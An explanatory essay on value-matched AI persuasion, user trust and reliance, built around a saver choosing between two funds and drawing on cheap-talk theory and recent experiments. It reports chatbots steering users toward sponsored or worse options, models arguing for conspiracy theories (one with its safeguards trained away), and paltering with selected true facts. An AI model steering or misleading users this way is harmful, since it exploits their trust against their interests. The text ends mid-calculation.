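# Persuasive AI and user trust: when matching messages to a person's values helps or harms their decisions

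## What does it mean for an AI to match its message to your values?

Value matching means fitting a message to what its recipient cares about. Advertisers and political campaigns have long tried it on whole groups of customers or voters. Chatbots can do it for one person in the middle of a conversation, and their makers have built features that make this possible. Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang (2026) note in *Personalized to Persuade* that ChatGPT and Claude both let users enter their occupation, interests or values, store memories about the user, and draw on those memories in later answers.

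An AI can match its message to a person's values to persuade them, that is, to change what they believe, want or do through communication. It can also do this to give good advice, since an adviser who doesn't know a client's priorities will often recommend the wrong thing. It matters whether the AI uses the person's values to find the right answer or only to make an answer chosen on other grounds easier to accept, though the two replies can read almost the same.

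### A saver and two funds

Suppose a nurse has £10,000 to invest. She tells a chatbot that the environment matters more to her than anything else and asks which of two funds to buy. The green fund owns no fossil-fuel companies and charges 0.8% a year, or £80. The broad fund owns shares across the whole stock market, including oil companies, and charges 0.1%, or £10. Both funds earn the same before fees. Sustainable investing often involves this kind of trade-off between financial and other aims, according to *ESG Beliefs of Large Language Models* (2026), which compares the investing preferences of AI models with those of human investors.

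The chatbot could start from her priority and work towards a choice. It would look up what each fund owns, ask whether she would pay £70 a year to stay out of oil, and recommend the green fund if so. If its operator earns a commission on the broad fund, the chatbot might instead start from that recommendation and use the environment to sell it, telling her that the broad fund saves her £70 a year, enough to restore a patch of peatland. Or it might just tell her that putting the planet first is admirable.

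*Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (Park, Varadarajan and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two ways an AI can match a user's values. *Decision alignment* means that the AI recommends the option the user's values favour. *Reason alignment* means that the AI justifies its recommendation by values the user holds, whichever option it recommends. The team showed 121 people eight everyday dilemmas, each with replies from three AI advisers. For example, a participant who ranks caring for friends above achievement might have to choose between a friend's birthday party and preparing for a presentation at work. One adviser recommended the party because being there shows care, which is both kinds of alignment. Another recommended the party because turning up builds a reputation, which is decision alignment only. The third recommended staying home because caring for a friend also means not overextending oneself,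 which is reason alignment only.

The saver's case needs two more terms. *Interest alignment* means that the AI, or whoever directs it, aims at the outcome that is good for the user. *Contextualisation* means explaining something through the user's background, such as a job or a hobby, without changing the content. Any of the four can occur without the others:

| Reply to the saver | Who is behind it | What is present |
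|---|---|---|
| Buy the green fund. Its price is climbing and everyone is piling in. | A firm that earns commission on the green fund | Decision alignment only |
| Buy the broad fund. The £70 you save each year could restore peatland. | A firm that earns commission on the broad fund | Reason alignment only |
| Buy the broad fund. It costs you £70 a year less. | An operator with no stake, who wants her to do well | Interest alignment only |
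| Buy the broad fund. A high fee is like a slow bleed: you hardly notice it on any one day. | A firm that earns commission on the broad fund | Contextualisation only |

The firm that sells the green fund gives the saver what suits her only by luck. The operator with no stake means well but overrides her values because it considers only money.

The peatland reply is harder to dismiss. If she really would give the £70 away, the argument might be correct, and her concern for the environment would then favour the broad fund. A person's values seldom determine the best option by themselves. Park and colleagues began with 200 published dilemmas and had two language models map each one onto a pair of competing values. Only 18 passed the filters, which required, among other things, that both models name the same pair and rate the fit as high. In less clear cases, someone has to judge which option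 a value favours, and a seller can skew that judgment. The peatland reply is suspect because the chatbot would have found an environmental argument for whichever fund paid the commission.

Users can rarely observe interest alignment. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, a 2026 study, illustrates what its absence can look like. Chatbots presented shoppers with books, some of which were sponsored. When the models were not told to persuade, they described sponsored and other books in nearly the same language. When they were, they used superlatives and emotional language for sponsored books 96 percentage points more often than for the alternatives, and attached caveats and warnings to the alternatives 55 points more often. Outright fabrication was rare, at 3 points. Most of the steering therefore happened through emphasis, which a fact-check would have done little to catch.

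Such steering can be easy to undo. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) reports that a user request of about thirty tokens (word fragments) removed the tilt towards sponsored products in all twelve models tested, though it identifies harmful sponsored products as an exception. But a user has to suspect steering before making the request, and *Monetizing Intelligence* (2026) warns that people can fail to recognise a sponsored recommendation inside a reply. The same paper notes that OpenAI and Microsoft both state that sponsored content should not influence their chatbots' ordinary answers. *AI and My Values* (Yun, Su and Wang, 2026) warns of "weaponized empathy", in which a system mirrors someone's values perfectly while acting against their interests.

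Contextualisation seems more innocent because it doesn't change the argument. Yazan and colleagues tested it on its own in an experiment with 407 people about the budget for a fictional flood barrier. An AI assistant argued against a panel of experts using the same pre-written counterarguments with everyone, but for some participants it explained them through analogies from their own work, studies or hobbies. A chatbot does the same when it explains a fund's fee to a nurse by comparing it to a slow bleed. The analogy doesn't draw on her values, and it may simply be good teaching.

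*Sycophancy* is an AI's tendency to agree with, validate or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy or good advice. A chatbot that praises the saver's principles without giving her any advice is being sycophantic. Sycophancy can be mistaken for decision alignment. Suppose the green fund did own oil companies, and the saver leaned towards it because of its name. A sycophantic chatbot would agree with her, whereas a decision-aligned one would tell her about the oil companies. *Manipulation* is influence that works by bypassing or undermining a person's capacity to judge reasons, though philosophers disagree about exactly how it does so.

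### Stated, measured and inferred values

All of this assumes that the AI has some idea of what the user values. A *stated* value is one that a person says they hold, as the saver did. A *measured* value is one shown by a questionnaire. An *inferred* value is one that a system estimates from behaviour or stored conversations, such as what the saver told the chatbot last winter about her holidays and her heating bill.

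The usual questionnaire comes from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz. His *A Proposal for Measuring Value Orientations across Nations* (2003), written for the European Social Survey, defines values as desirable goals that apply across situations, vary in importance and guide people's lives. The theory arranges ten values in a circle: self-direction, stimulation, hedonism, achievement, power, security, conformity, tradition, benevolence and universalism. Neighbouring values, such as power and achievement, share a motive, while pursuing a value tends to get in the way of those on the opposite side. Care for nature belongs to universalism and wealth belongs to power, on the far side of the circle, so the theory predicts the saver's dilemma. Schwartz also holds that trade-offs between competing values guide action, which makes a person's ranking of values more informative than how warmly they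 speak of any one.

The Portrait Values Questionnaire measures this ranking indirectly. Respondents read a description of a person in a sentence or two, then answer "How much like you is this person?" by choosing one of six options from "very much like me" to "not like me at all". Item 19 of the 21-item version describes someone who "strongly believes that people should care for nature". Universalism has three items and every other value has two. The score for each value is the average of its items. Because some people rate nearly everything highly, researchers then adjust for each person's general level, for instance by subtracting their average across all 21 answers.

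The saver might be surprised to find that her scores rank wealth and status above universalism, even though she rates the nature item highest. Suppose she gives that item a 6, but only a 3 to each of the other universalism items, which concern equal treatment for everyone and listening to people who are different. Her universalism score is 4, or −0.2 after correction if her average over all items is 4.2. Suppose she also gives a 5 to being rich, because money is tight, and a 4 to being in charge. Her power score is then 4.5, or +0.3 after correction. Park and colleagues took the higher of two competing scores as a participant's priority, so they would classify her as prioritizing power.

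The score combines things that she treats as separate, so she has not contradicted herself. *Schwartz's Theory of Human Values*, a working paper that tested the questionnaire on two samples, argues against combining values this way and proposes 15 narrower ones, including the preservation of nature. Yun and colleagues used the revised questionnaire, which has 57 items and 19 values and also scores nature separately.

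Schwartz also addresses the worry that people pay lip service to values they do not live by. He answers that in many countries the scores correlate with behaviour, including consumer purchases, voting and environmental behaviour. The strength of the link varies a lot. In an Israeli sample, tradition values correlated at .48 with religiosity, but in a South African sample of 3,210 people, no value had a correlation with alcohol use stronger than .18 in either direction. Correlations like these are useful for studying populations but are a rather weak basis for predicting which fund one saver will buy.

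Inferring values from conversations introduces its own errors. Yun and colleagues had 20 people chat with an AI companion for about a month, then had a model use only the chats to predict each person's answers to the 57 items. On average, the model's answers matched the person's own 30% of the time and were within one point 64% of the time. Two people answering at random on six-point scales would be within one point of each other 44% of the time. One participant rated caring for nature 6 out of 6, but the model gave him a 2. He had talked about meditation and expected the model to connect that with caring for nature. Another participant rated herself 5 and also got a 2, which she thought was fair because she cared about nature but did little for it. In other cases, the model gave low scores to values that hadn't come up in the chats, as it did with one man's rating for national security.

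The values an AI infers also depend on whom a person is talking to. In *Value Faces*, Koo, Rashed and Jahanbakhsh (2026) used 79 chat logs from 18 people to build a separate value profile for each relationship. Using only these profiles, a classifier matched unseen conversations to the right relationship at twice the odds of guessing. A saver who talks about thrift with her brother and climate with her friends would get two different profiles from her chats, but one general profile from the questionnaire. Koo and colleagues do not treat any relationship's profile as more authentic than the rest. That seems right, so a chatbot with conflicting information about the saver's values has a good reason to ask her.

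### Trust and reliance

Even if the chatbot has got her values right and she warms to it, she may not buy the fund. *Trust* is an attitude, a willingness to be vulnerable to an adviser because one expects it to be competent and well-intentioned, whereas *reliance* is the behaviour of acting on its advice. A person can trust a chatbot and still ignore it on a particular question, or distrust it and follow it because there is no one else to ask. In the flood-barrier experiment, participants who rated their own AI literacy higher relied on the assistant more but did not trust it more.

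More reliance is an improvement only if the advice is good. *Over-reliance* is following wrong advice, *under-reliance* is rejecting right advice, and *appropriate reliance* is following advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments that measure these things and found no consensus on how to do it. Twenty of them used a two-step procedure, in which people answer alone, see the AI's advice, and may then revise. That makes it possible to compute two ratios, which He, Kuiper and Gadiraju (2023), in *Knowing About Knowing*, set out and which about ten of the reviewed studies report:

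- Relative AI reliance: of the cases where the person began wrong and the AI was right, the share in which the person switched to the right answer.
- Relative self-reliance: of the cases where the person began right and the AI was wrong, the share in which the person stuck to the right answer.

Imagine that the saver answers 40 two-option factual questions about funds, such as which of a pair charges less. On 20 of them, she and the chatbot agree from the start and are right. On another 10, she starts out wrong and the chatbot is right. She switches on 8 of these, so her relative AI reliance is 0.8. On the last 10, she starts out right and the chatbot is wrong. She keeps her answer on only 3, so her relative self-reliance is 0.3. Although her score rises from 30 correct answers to 31, she can hardly tell good corrections from bad ones, since she accepted 80% of the good ones and 70% of the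 bad.

Cruder measures don't capture this because they don depend on who was right. The *switch fraction* is the share of disagreements in which she switched to the chatbot's answer, here 15 out of 20. The *agreement fraction* is the share of her final answers that match the chatbot's, here 35 out of 40.

Studies also differ in how they treat cases where the advice changed nothing. If the saver and the chatbot start with the same wrong answer and she keeps it, the older approach counts this as over-reliance, while the two ratios exclude it because she and the chatbot never disagreed. Raees and Papangelis count ten studies that use each approach, plus two that assess whether the technology's influence on the person was beneficial or detrimental. Over-reliance rates from different papers may therefore not be comparable.

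### What counts as a good decision

Nearly all these measures require a known correct answer. Raees and Papangelis point out that researchers developed them mostly on classification tasks with a fixed right answer, and that the output of generative AI often has none. Accuracy is the standard for a decision that depends on facts, such as which fund charges less, but the saver is asking which fund to buy, and no answer to that holds for every saver.

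In that case, a good choice is one that fits her considered values, meaning the priorities she would hold after seeing the fees and holdings and thinking about the trade-off. What she first told the chatbot is evidence of those priorities, but she may revise it. If she decides that avoiding oil shares isn't worth £70 a year to her, the broad fund fits her better than the one that matched what she first said. An AI can be decision-aligned with her opening statement, or with her questionnaire, and still leave her with a choice she would reject on reflection.

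An AI can also shift the values a person uses to judge a choice. The man whom Yun and colleagues' system marked down on national security had rated its importance to him 5 out of 6, while the model rated it 2. The model explained that he did not really think about the subject, and he agreed after reading this. Yun and colleagues attribute his agreement to automation bias, the tendency to defer to a machine's output. He may instead have learned something about himself, but the evidence favors their reading, because the system based its rating only on his not having mentioned the subject. When a person's account of their own values changes like this, a good fit between their choice and their values may be partly due to the AI.

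So a reliable decision must also be independent of arbitrary influences, which are things that give the person no reason to choose either way, such as which fund the chatbot named first or which fund company paid for the placement. Researchers can test for this by changing one of these features and checking whether people's choices change. Suppose that 1,000 savers with the same priorities are split at random between a chatbot that the green fund sponsors and one that the broad fund sponsors. If 70% of savers buy the green fund in one group and 40% do in the other, the sponsor made the difference for at least 30 savers in every 100. This reveals a problem even if nobody knows which fund was right for them. But the test would miss a chatbot that pushed every saver towards the broad fund regardless of who paid or how it ordered the options, and the saver who wanted to avoid oil companies could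 still end up owning them.

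## When does following a persuasive AI make decisions more accurate?

When a question has a right answer, following an AI makes a person more accurate if the AI is right more often than the person, or if the person can tell its good advice from its bad advice. A simple model shows how these two conditions combine and why a more persuasive AI can raise or lower accuracy.

### Acceptance and discernment

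Suppose the saver is again answering factual questions about funds, each with two options. Alone, she would be right with probability q. The chatbot is right with probability p, and its errors are independent of hers, so the questions that trip her up are no harder for the chatbot than the rest. If she adopts its answer at a rate a, whether or not it is right, she gets the chatbot's accuracy on that share of the questions and her own on the others:

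accuracy = (1 − a)q + ap = q + a(p − q)

Suppose she is right 70% of the time on her own. If the chatbot is right 80% of the time, raising her acceptance rate from 50% to 80% lifts her accuracy from 75% to 78%. If the chatbot is right only 60% of the time, the same increase cuts her accuracy from 65% to 62%. A confident tone or a mention of peatland may raise her acceptance rate, a, but neither changes p − q, the chatbot's accuracy minus her own, which determines whether the increase helps her.

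Most people don't accept advice quite so blindly. Let a1 be her relative AI reliance, the rate at which she accepts good corrections, and let a2 be one minus her relative self-reliance, the rate at which she accepts bad ones. Her accuracy is then:

accuracy = q + p·a1(1 − q) − (1 − p)·a2·q

The middle term counts the errors the chatbot corrects, and the last term counts the right answers it spoils. With the weaker chatbot (p = 0.60), if a1 is 0.8 and a2 is 0.3, her accuracy rises from 0.70 to 0.76, even though the chatbot is less accurate than she is. Out of 100 questions, only the chatbot is right on 18, and she corrects her answer on 14.4 of those. She alone is right on 28 and loses 8.4 of them by following the chatbot.

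Her accuracy improves whenever a1/a2 is greater than (1 − p)q / [p(1 − q)]. With the weaker chatbot, she must accept good corrections more than about 1.6 times as readily as bad ones. Even a chatbot that chose its answers by coin toss would help her if she accepted its good corrections more than 2.3 times as readily as its bad ones, presumably because its arguments would make her reconsider questions she had rushed.

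If the weaker chatbot becomes more persuasive and raises both of her acceptance rates by 0.1, her accuracy falls from 0.76 to 0.75. An equal increase in the two rates always changes accuracy by that increase times (p − q), however discerning she was before. She can therefore benefit from a chatbot that is less accurate than she is, yet become less accurate after such an increase. Greater persuasiveness helps her here only if it raises a1 sufficiently more than a2, which requires arguments that are more convincing when they are correct.

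The assumption of independent errors matters most for a discerning user. If the weaker chatbot were right only on questions she already gets right, it could not correct any of her errors, and her accuracy would fall to 0.67. A chatbot that repeated the popular misconceptions she holds would come close to this case.

### When the adviser has a motive

How often an AI gives the right answer depends on what its operator wants as well as on how capable the model is. If the chatbot always recommends the broad fund because that fund pays a commission, p is the share of savers for whom the broad fund is the better choice, and a more capable model wouldn't raise p.

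In *Strategic Information Transmission*, Crawford and Sobel (1982) worked out how much a person can learn from an adviser whose interests differ from their own. In their model, a sender has information that a receiver lacks and sends a message about it. The receiver then takes an action that affects them both. Economists call the message *cheap talk* because the choice of message doesn't directly affect the sender's payoff and the receiver cannot check what it says.

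Suppose the saver wants to know how much of her £10,000 to put into shares and how much to keep in cash. Call the right fraction to put into shares t. As far as she knows, t is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, while the chatbot has its exact value. Her loss is the squared difference between t and the fraction she invests. The operator earns a little on shares, so its ideal fraction is t + b, and its loss is the squared difference between t + b and the fraction she invests. The bias b measures the conflict of interest. If b is 0.05, the operator would like her to invest £500 more than is best for her.

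The chatbot cannot credibly give her an exact figure. If she believed its figures, the operator would have it add £500. If she learned to subtract £500, the operator would have it add £1,000, and so on.

Vaguer messages can still be credible, though. In the most informative equilibrium (where neither side would gain by changing its behaviour alone), the chatbot reports only whether the right amount is low (below £1,333), middling or high (above £4,667). She invests the midpoint of the reported range, which is £667, £3,000 or £7,333. The operator has no reason to exaggerate, because the next message up would overshoot its own target. For example, when the right amount is £1,000, the operator wants her to invest £1,500, and £667 is closer to that than £3,000 is.

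Because the advice is vague, her error is larger than the bias alone would suggest. Her typical error (the root mean square) is about £1,260, two and a half times the £500 by which the operator wants to mislead her. It is still far below the £2,890 she would face with no advice.

Each range has to be wider than the one below it by 4b, so a larger bias b leaves room for fewer ranges. N ranges fit only if 2bN(N − 1) is less than 1. Dean (2017) derives this condition step by step in the lecture notes *Cheap Talk*. With a bias of 0.05, at most three ranges fit. With a bias of 0.25 or more, only one fits, and it covers every possible amount, so she learns nothing from the message.

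If the operator wants her to take the same action regardless of the facts, as with the commission on the broad fund, a message that has no direct consequences for the operator can't inform her. Farrell and Rabin explain why in *Cheap Talk* (1996), using the example of a job applicant who wants the better-paid post whether or not she has the ability for it. Applicants would claim high ability whether or not they had it, so the employer learns nothing by asking.

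For the same reason, a chatbot's claim to share the saver's values is weak evidence that its operator shares them. Suppose she thinks there is a 50% chance that the operator cares about the environment as she does. If every operator would have its chatbot claim to care, hearing the claim should leave her at 50%. Even if one in ten indifferent operators were unwilling to make the claim falsely, she should move only to 53%. A warm and fluent statement of her priorities gives her no more reason than a clumsy one to believe that the operator's interests align with hers, since any operator can easily have its chatbot produce either.

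A list of the fund's holdings is more informative if she can check it, because an operator whose fund owns oil companies cannot produce a list without them that passes her check. In *Lecture 4* of an MIT course, Wolitzky (2024) distinguishes cheap talk from models of this kind, in which the messages the sender can send depend on the truth.

The same lecture shows that an adviser who obviously wants to sell can still be informative about some things. In Wolitzky's example, a seller has two goods and earns the same from either. The buyer will take at most one and cannot judge their quality. The buyer learns nothing from the seller's praise of both goods, but can believe the seller about which is better, because the seller gains nothing by naming the wrong one. This comparison raises the chance of a sale from one half to two thirds and leaves both sides better off. By the same logic, the saver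 could believe an operator's comparison of the two funds if both funds paid the operator the same commission, while ignoring its advice on whether to invest at all.

All of this assumes she knows the operator's bias and reasons correctly about it. Farrell and Rabin remark that real people seem to question each other's statements less than they should according to the theory. The experiments on AI advice suggest that people don't question chatbots enough either.

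### When the AI argues for the wrong answer

Two experiments come close to the accuracy model because they use tasks with right answers, real payments and a persuader whose side the researchers chose at random.

In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) gave 888 people a quiz of ten two-option questions drawn from trivia, illusions and forecasts, and paid them for correct answers. Some people worked alone. Others chatted with Claude 3.5 Sonnet or with a person who earned money for persuading them. For each question, the researchers randomly assigned the persuader to argue for the right answer or the wrong one. The quiz takers knew only that their partner could be a human or an AI and that its input "may or may not be helpful". A follow-up study used DeepSeek v3 and replaced the forecasts with questions about finance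 and conspiracy theories.

Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026), in *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, had investors choose between two providers of a fund that tracked the same index. The investors first decided how much of an income of 100 units to invest in each of six periods. One provider took 2 units from each payment and 9% of the final value, and the other took 6 units and 3%. Before any market movement, someone who invests 100 units a period keeps (100 − 2) × 0.91 = 89.2 with the first provider and (100 − 6) × 0.97 = 91.2 with the second. Someone who invests 40 keeps 34.6 with the first and 33.0 with the second. The second provider is better for anyone who invests more than just under 67 units a period.

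For any given investor, one provider is therefore strictly worse in every possible market. Nothing could justify a higher fee here, whereas the saver's values could justify one because her two funds own different companies.

Some of the investors received no advice. The others chatted with a person or with a chatbot based on OpenAI's GPT-5 mini, which had instructions to promote one of the providers, chosen at random. The table shows the percentage of right answers in both experiments.

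| Adviser | No adviser | Adviser argues for the right answer | Adviser argues for the wrong answer | How often the adviser must be right to break even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quiz: Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 70.2 | 82.4 | 55.1 | 55% |
| Quiz: paid human | 70.2 | 78.0 | 62.4 | 50% |
| Follow-up quiz: DeepSeek v3 | 75.3 | 83.6 | 57.8 | 68% |
| Funds: chatbot | 63.7 | 87.2 | 34.4 | 55% |
| Funds: chatbot presented as the bank's | 63.7 | 90.0 | 35.2 | 52% |
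| Funds: lay human | 63.7 | 80.1 | 48.8 | 48% |
| Funds: professional adviser | 63.7 | 82.2 | 38.4 | 58% |

The last column, calculated from the other three, shows how often an adviser would have to take the right side for people to do as well as they did alone, assuming they responded to each argument as they did in the experiment. People who accepted advice blindly would need an adviser as accurate as they were alone, which means 70% in the first quiz and 64% with the funds. The column's figures for the chatbots are lower, so people did show some discernment.

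The averages also give rough estimates of a1 and a2. In the first quiz, Claude corrected about 41% of the answers people would have got wrong and spoiled about 22% of those they would have got right. With the funds, the neutrally presented chatbot corrected 65% and spoiled 46%. People using DeepSeek were less discerning, and DeepSeek would have had to be right 68% of the time to be worth consulting.

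Because of the random draw, each chatbot argued for the right answer only about half the time. That wasn't often enough for any chatbot's good advice to make up for its bad advice, so on average people were slightly less accurate with a chatbot than without one.

The models could identify the better option, at least with the funds. When Greubel and colleagues asked GPT-5 mini to identify the better provider for 1,000 random amounts, it was right 99% of the time. With a neutral instruction, almost anyone would have gained by following it. An instruction to promote one provider reduced its p from 0.99 to about 0.5 without making it any less convincing.

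Knowing about a conflict of interest didn't help the investors either. Those who used the bank's chatbot learned that another participant, playing the bank, would receive a bonus that depended on their choice, yet the chatbot influenced them as much as the neutral one did. They didn't know which provider triggered the bonus, so they couldn't correct for the bias in one direction. The sensible response would have been to ignore the recommendation and do the arithmetic. Many may have thought they were doing roughly that, because the chatbots discussed the providers' fees in 91% of conversations. Since roughly half of those conversations promoted the worse provider, most of the bad advice must also have included an argument about fees.

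In both experiments, the AI tended to sway people more than human persuaders did, though the result depends on which humans it is compared with. Professional advisers were nearly as persuasive as the chatbot when they promoted the worse provider, and the difference was not statistically significant. That group had only 200 investors, and Greubel and colleagues treat the comparison as exploratory. DeepSeek was more persuasive than the human persuaders only when it argued for wrong answers.

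Part of Claude's advantage in the quiz may have come from sounding certain. It wrote about 70 words per chat, compared with the humans' 14, and used words such as "absolutely" and "definitely" more often. Liu and colleagues found that the density of these words statistically accounted for some of Claude's lead, but this analysis cannot show that the words caused it. A persuader can say "definitely" in support of either answer, so this kind of certainty should raise both a1 and a2.

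Being good at the decision gave investors little protection from bad advice. Among those who put in 67 units or more, 87.7% chose the better provider without advice, but only 48.4% did when the neutral chatbot promoted the worse one. Among those who put in less, 28.1% chose the better provider without advice, and 74.4% did when the chatbot promoted it. The two groups seem to have been about equally able to tell good advice from bad. In each, the chatbot reversed roughly 45% of right choices when it promoted the worse provider and about 60% of wrong choices when it promoted the better one. But because the first group made more right choices without advice, an adviser would have had to be right 84% of the time to leave its accuracy unchanged, compared with 21% for the second group.

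The first group may not have understood the problem much better than the second. The first group scored higher on financial literacy, but the better provider for them also charged the lower percentage fee. Greubel and colleagues suspect that many people pick the lower percentage, which would have made the first group look skilled and the second look inept.

An AI with a hidden aim doesn't seem to need special techniques to steer people. Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, gave 233 people hypothetical purchases or emotional dilemmas. Each scenario had one good option and three designed to be harmful, such as a product with a low price and an expensive subscription. Participants rated the options, talked to an assistant based on GPT-4o for at least ten turns, and rated them again. The researchers instructed one assistant to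 benefit the user and a second to steer the user towards one of the harmful options. They gave a third the same aim as the second, plus a list of manipulative tactics from the psychological literature.

For purchases, people switched to a harmful option in about 61% of cases with the second assistant and 60% with the third. The rate with the neutral assistant was 28% according to the paper's results section but 36% according to its abstract. For emotional dilemmas, the rate was about 42% with both steering assistants and 13% with the neutral one. The list of tactics therefore made almost no difference to how many people switched.

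Users' satisfaction would not have revealed which assistants were steering them. In purchase decisions, 87% of people found the second assistant helpful, compared with 97.5% for the neutral one, and only 13% mentioned any sign of an ulterior motive. That figure rose to 29% for the third assistant, which had a list of tactics.

This evidence is weaker than the evidence from the quiz and the funds. The decisions were imaginary. No group made them without an AI, so it is hard to say how many of the neutral group's bad switches the assistant caused. The "right" answer to an emotional dilemma is also more open to dispute than the right choice between two identical funds, which is the cheaper one.

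### Do true claims persuade better than false ones?

If arguments for true conclusions were more convincing, a1 would exceed a2 without any effort from the user, and a more persuasive AI would be less of a worry. In the quiz, people ended up on Claude's side 88.6% of the time when it argued for the right answer and 45.7% of the time when it argued for the wrong one. Most of that gap existed without any persuasion, because about 70% of answers were right with no persuader.

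Whether arguments for right or wrong answers were more persuasive depends on how the effect is measured. Arguments for wrong answers lowered accuracy by 15.1 points, while arguments for right answers raised it by 12.2. But people started with more right answers than wrong ones, and as a share of the answers they could change, arguments for right answers had the larger effect. Even this may have little to do with truth, because people who are wrong in a quiz are often guessing, while people who are right often know the answer, and guesses are easier to change no matter who is arguing.

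A test is cleaner when it starts with people who are unsure. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked 3,996 Americans across four studies to name a conspiracy theory they were uncertain about. Participants rated their belief in it from 0 to 100, discussed it with an AI instructed to argue for or against it, and rated it again. An automated fact-check of the first three studies classed 91% of the theories as false and 2% as true, so arguing for a theory nearly always meant arguing for a falsehood.

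In both studies, the AI was on average about as effective at moving these undecided people toward the false position as toward the true one. The first study used a version of GPT-4o that had been further trained to remove almost all its safeguards. It lowered belief in the theory by 12.1 points when it argued against it and raised belief by 13.6 when it argued in favour, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In the second study, the ordinary GPT-4o lowered belief by 12.9 points and raised it by 11.9. When instructed to promote the theory, it tried to do so in 97% of conversations.

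Participants in the first study even thought somewhat better of the AI that misled them. They rated its arguments 4.1 out of 5 for strength, compared with 3.8 for the AI that argued against the theory, and found it more collaborative. They considered the two about equally unbiased. Costello and colleagues suggest that people had picked theories they found partly credible, so the misleading AI agreed with them while the truthful one had to contradict them. If so, asking users to rate an AI's arguments will tend to favor the misleading AI.

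The third study added an instruction to use only accurate and truthful arguments. Arguing against the theories remained about as effective as before, at 11 points, but the effect of arguing for them fell to 4.6. In about 15% of the conversations where it was supposed to promote a theory, the AI made no real attempt and often ended up arguing against the theory as it set out the facts. Belief fell by 14 points in those conversations, which accounts for part of the drop. When the AI did try, its effect was 64% of the ordinary model's effect without the instruction.

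So the instruction gave truth an advantage that it did not get from the audience. The AI could still mislead people by carefully selecting true statements that support a false conclusion, a technique Costello and colleagues call *paltering*. Only 6% of the AI's checkable claims in favour of the theories were false in this study, down from 23% in the second. Even without the instruction, the most accurate quarter of the misleading conversations in the first two studies raised belief by about 11 points. The peatland argument would be an example of paltering if the restored patch were real and the chatbot left out the oil companies.

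How much protection people get also depends on the model. The fourth study tested four then-frontier models with their normal safeguards but explicit permission to invent evidence. Claude Opus 4.6 raised belief in the theories by 23 points, Grok 4 by 21 and Gemini 3 Pro by 16. GPT-5.2 mostly argued against the theories even when instructed to promote them, and belief fell by 14 points. Developers can evidently build models that resist being used this way, but in early 2026 users could not assume that the model they were using would do so.

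True arguments did better than false ones on some other measures. In the first study, 16% of people who heard the case against a theory moved by 40 points or more, compared with 7% of those who heard the case for it. False arguments more often moved people modestly, to thinking there might be something in the theory.

The difference was larger for what people would say in public. In the fourth study, participants wrote a social media post about the theory before and after the conversation and said how likely they would be to share it. Arguing against a theory reduced the share of people willing to post in its favour by about 24 percentage points. Arguing for one raised that share by less than 9 points with either Claude or Grok, and neither increase was clearly distinguishable from chance. People may be more careful when their reputation is at stake. Paying people to be right did not have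 the same effect in the quiz, where Claude still misled them.

Corrections also worked. In a second conversation after the first study, an AI told the misled participants what had happened and rebutted the false claims one by one. Their belief fell by 19 points, to about 6 points below where it had started. This is an encouraging sign that such beliefs may not take hold firmly, but the correction came immediately and could target the exact claims that were false. A saver who gets bad advice from a commercial chatbot is unlikely to get such a correction.

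Costello and colleagues pooled the four studies and found that people who trusted AI more changed their beliefs more, whether the AI argued for a theory or against it. Frequent users of AI changed theirs less. In the accuracy model, trusting an adviser before seeing any evidence about it raises both a1 and a2, so whether that trust helps depends on which AI the person is talking to.

People seem to get somewhat better at telling a particular adviser's good advice from its bad as they gain experience with it. In the quiz, compliance with Claude's wrong answers fell by about 1.6 percentage points with each question, while compliance with its right answers showed no significant decline. Compliance fell most sharply after people had noticed Claude was wrong. Once they had stayed at least 80% confident in a right answer while Claude argued against it, they went along with Claude 60.5% of the time,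 down from 72.6%. Compliance did not drop in this way when the persuader was human. But people could notice Claude's errors only on questions where they already knew the answer, and they had ten questions in which to do so. The saver is buying only one fund, and if the chatbot has steered her into the wrong one, she could take years to notice.

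## Does tailoring a message make an AI more persuasive than a good general argument?

Experiments give only modest support to the assumption, behind much of the worry about personalised AI, that a chatbot is more persuasive when it knows a person's values. In the largest experiment, information about the listener added less than half a point, on a 100-point scale, to a persuasive effect of about eight and a half points. The chatbots that steered investors towards the worse fund provider had no profile of each investor's values, and did it largely by talking about fees.

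### Why tailoring should work

People argued for positions in terms of their listeners' values before chatbots existed. Feinberg and Willer describe this technique, called *moral reframing*, as a way to communicate across political divides. It is reason alignment used to persuade, and it often draws on moral foundations theory, which sorts moral concerns into care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. Progressives tend to stress care and fairness, while conservatives often give more weight to loyalty, authority and purity. *Can AI Help Reduce Prejudice?* (Crabtree, Holbein and colleagues, 2026) cites work in which arguments for abortion rights won support when they fitted the audience's moral concerns.

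Personality matching fits a message to a person's traits. An advertiser might sell a phone to an extravert as a way to liven up a party and to an anxious person as a way to stay safe. Matz, Teeny and colleagues studied this kind of matching in *The Potential of Generative AI for Personalized Persuasion at Scale* (2024). In *Sensed but Not Told* (2026), Wei, Qu and colleagues cite that paper as evidence that messages fitted to people's personalities or values can outperform generic ones.

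The *elaboration likelihood model*, developed by the psychologists Richard Petty and John Cacioppo in the 1980s, suggests why matching might work. *Elaboration* is the mental effort a person puts into thinking about a message. On the *central route*, people think through an argument and may raise objections to it. On the *peripheral route*, they pay little attention and rely on cues such as how familiar the source seems. The model predicts that attitude changes last longer when they come through the central route.

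Tailoring could make a message more persuasive by increasing trust or by prompting closer thought. If a chatbot compares a fund's fee to a slow bleed, a nurse may trust it more because it seems familiar. She may also see the fee as more relevant to her and think harder about it. But thinking harder helps the persuader only if the argument holds up. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025) note in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* that closer thought sometimes makes people more resistant.

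For tailoring to help, different people also have to respond to different arguments. Suppose a campaign for a home-insulation subsidy has two arguments, one about the climate and one about heating bills. Half of its audience cares most about the climate. The climate argument raises support among these people by 10 points on a 100-point scale and among everyone else by 4, and the bills argument does the reverse. If the campaign sends everyone the same argument, support rises by 7 points on average. If it knows which argument suits each person and sends that one, support rises by 10, so tailoring adds 3 points.

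Errors in the profiles reduce that gain. If the campaign sorts a share r of its audience correctly, the average effect is:

10r + 4(1 − r) = 4 + 6r

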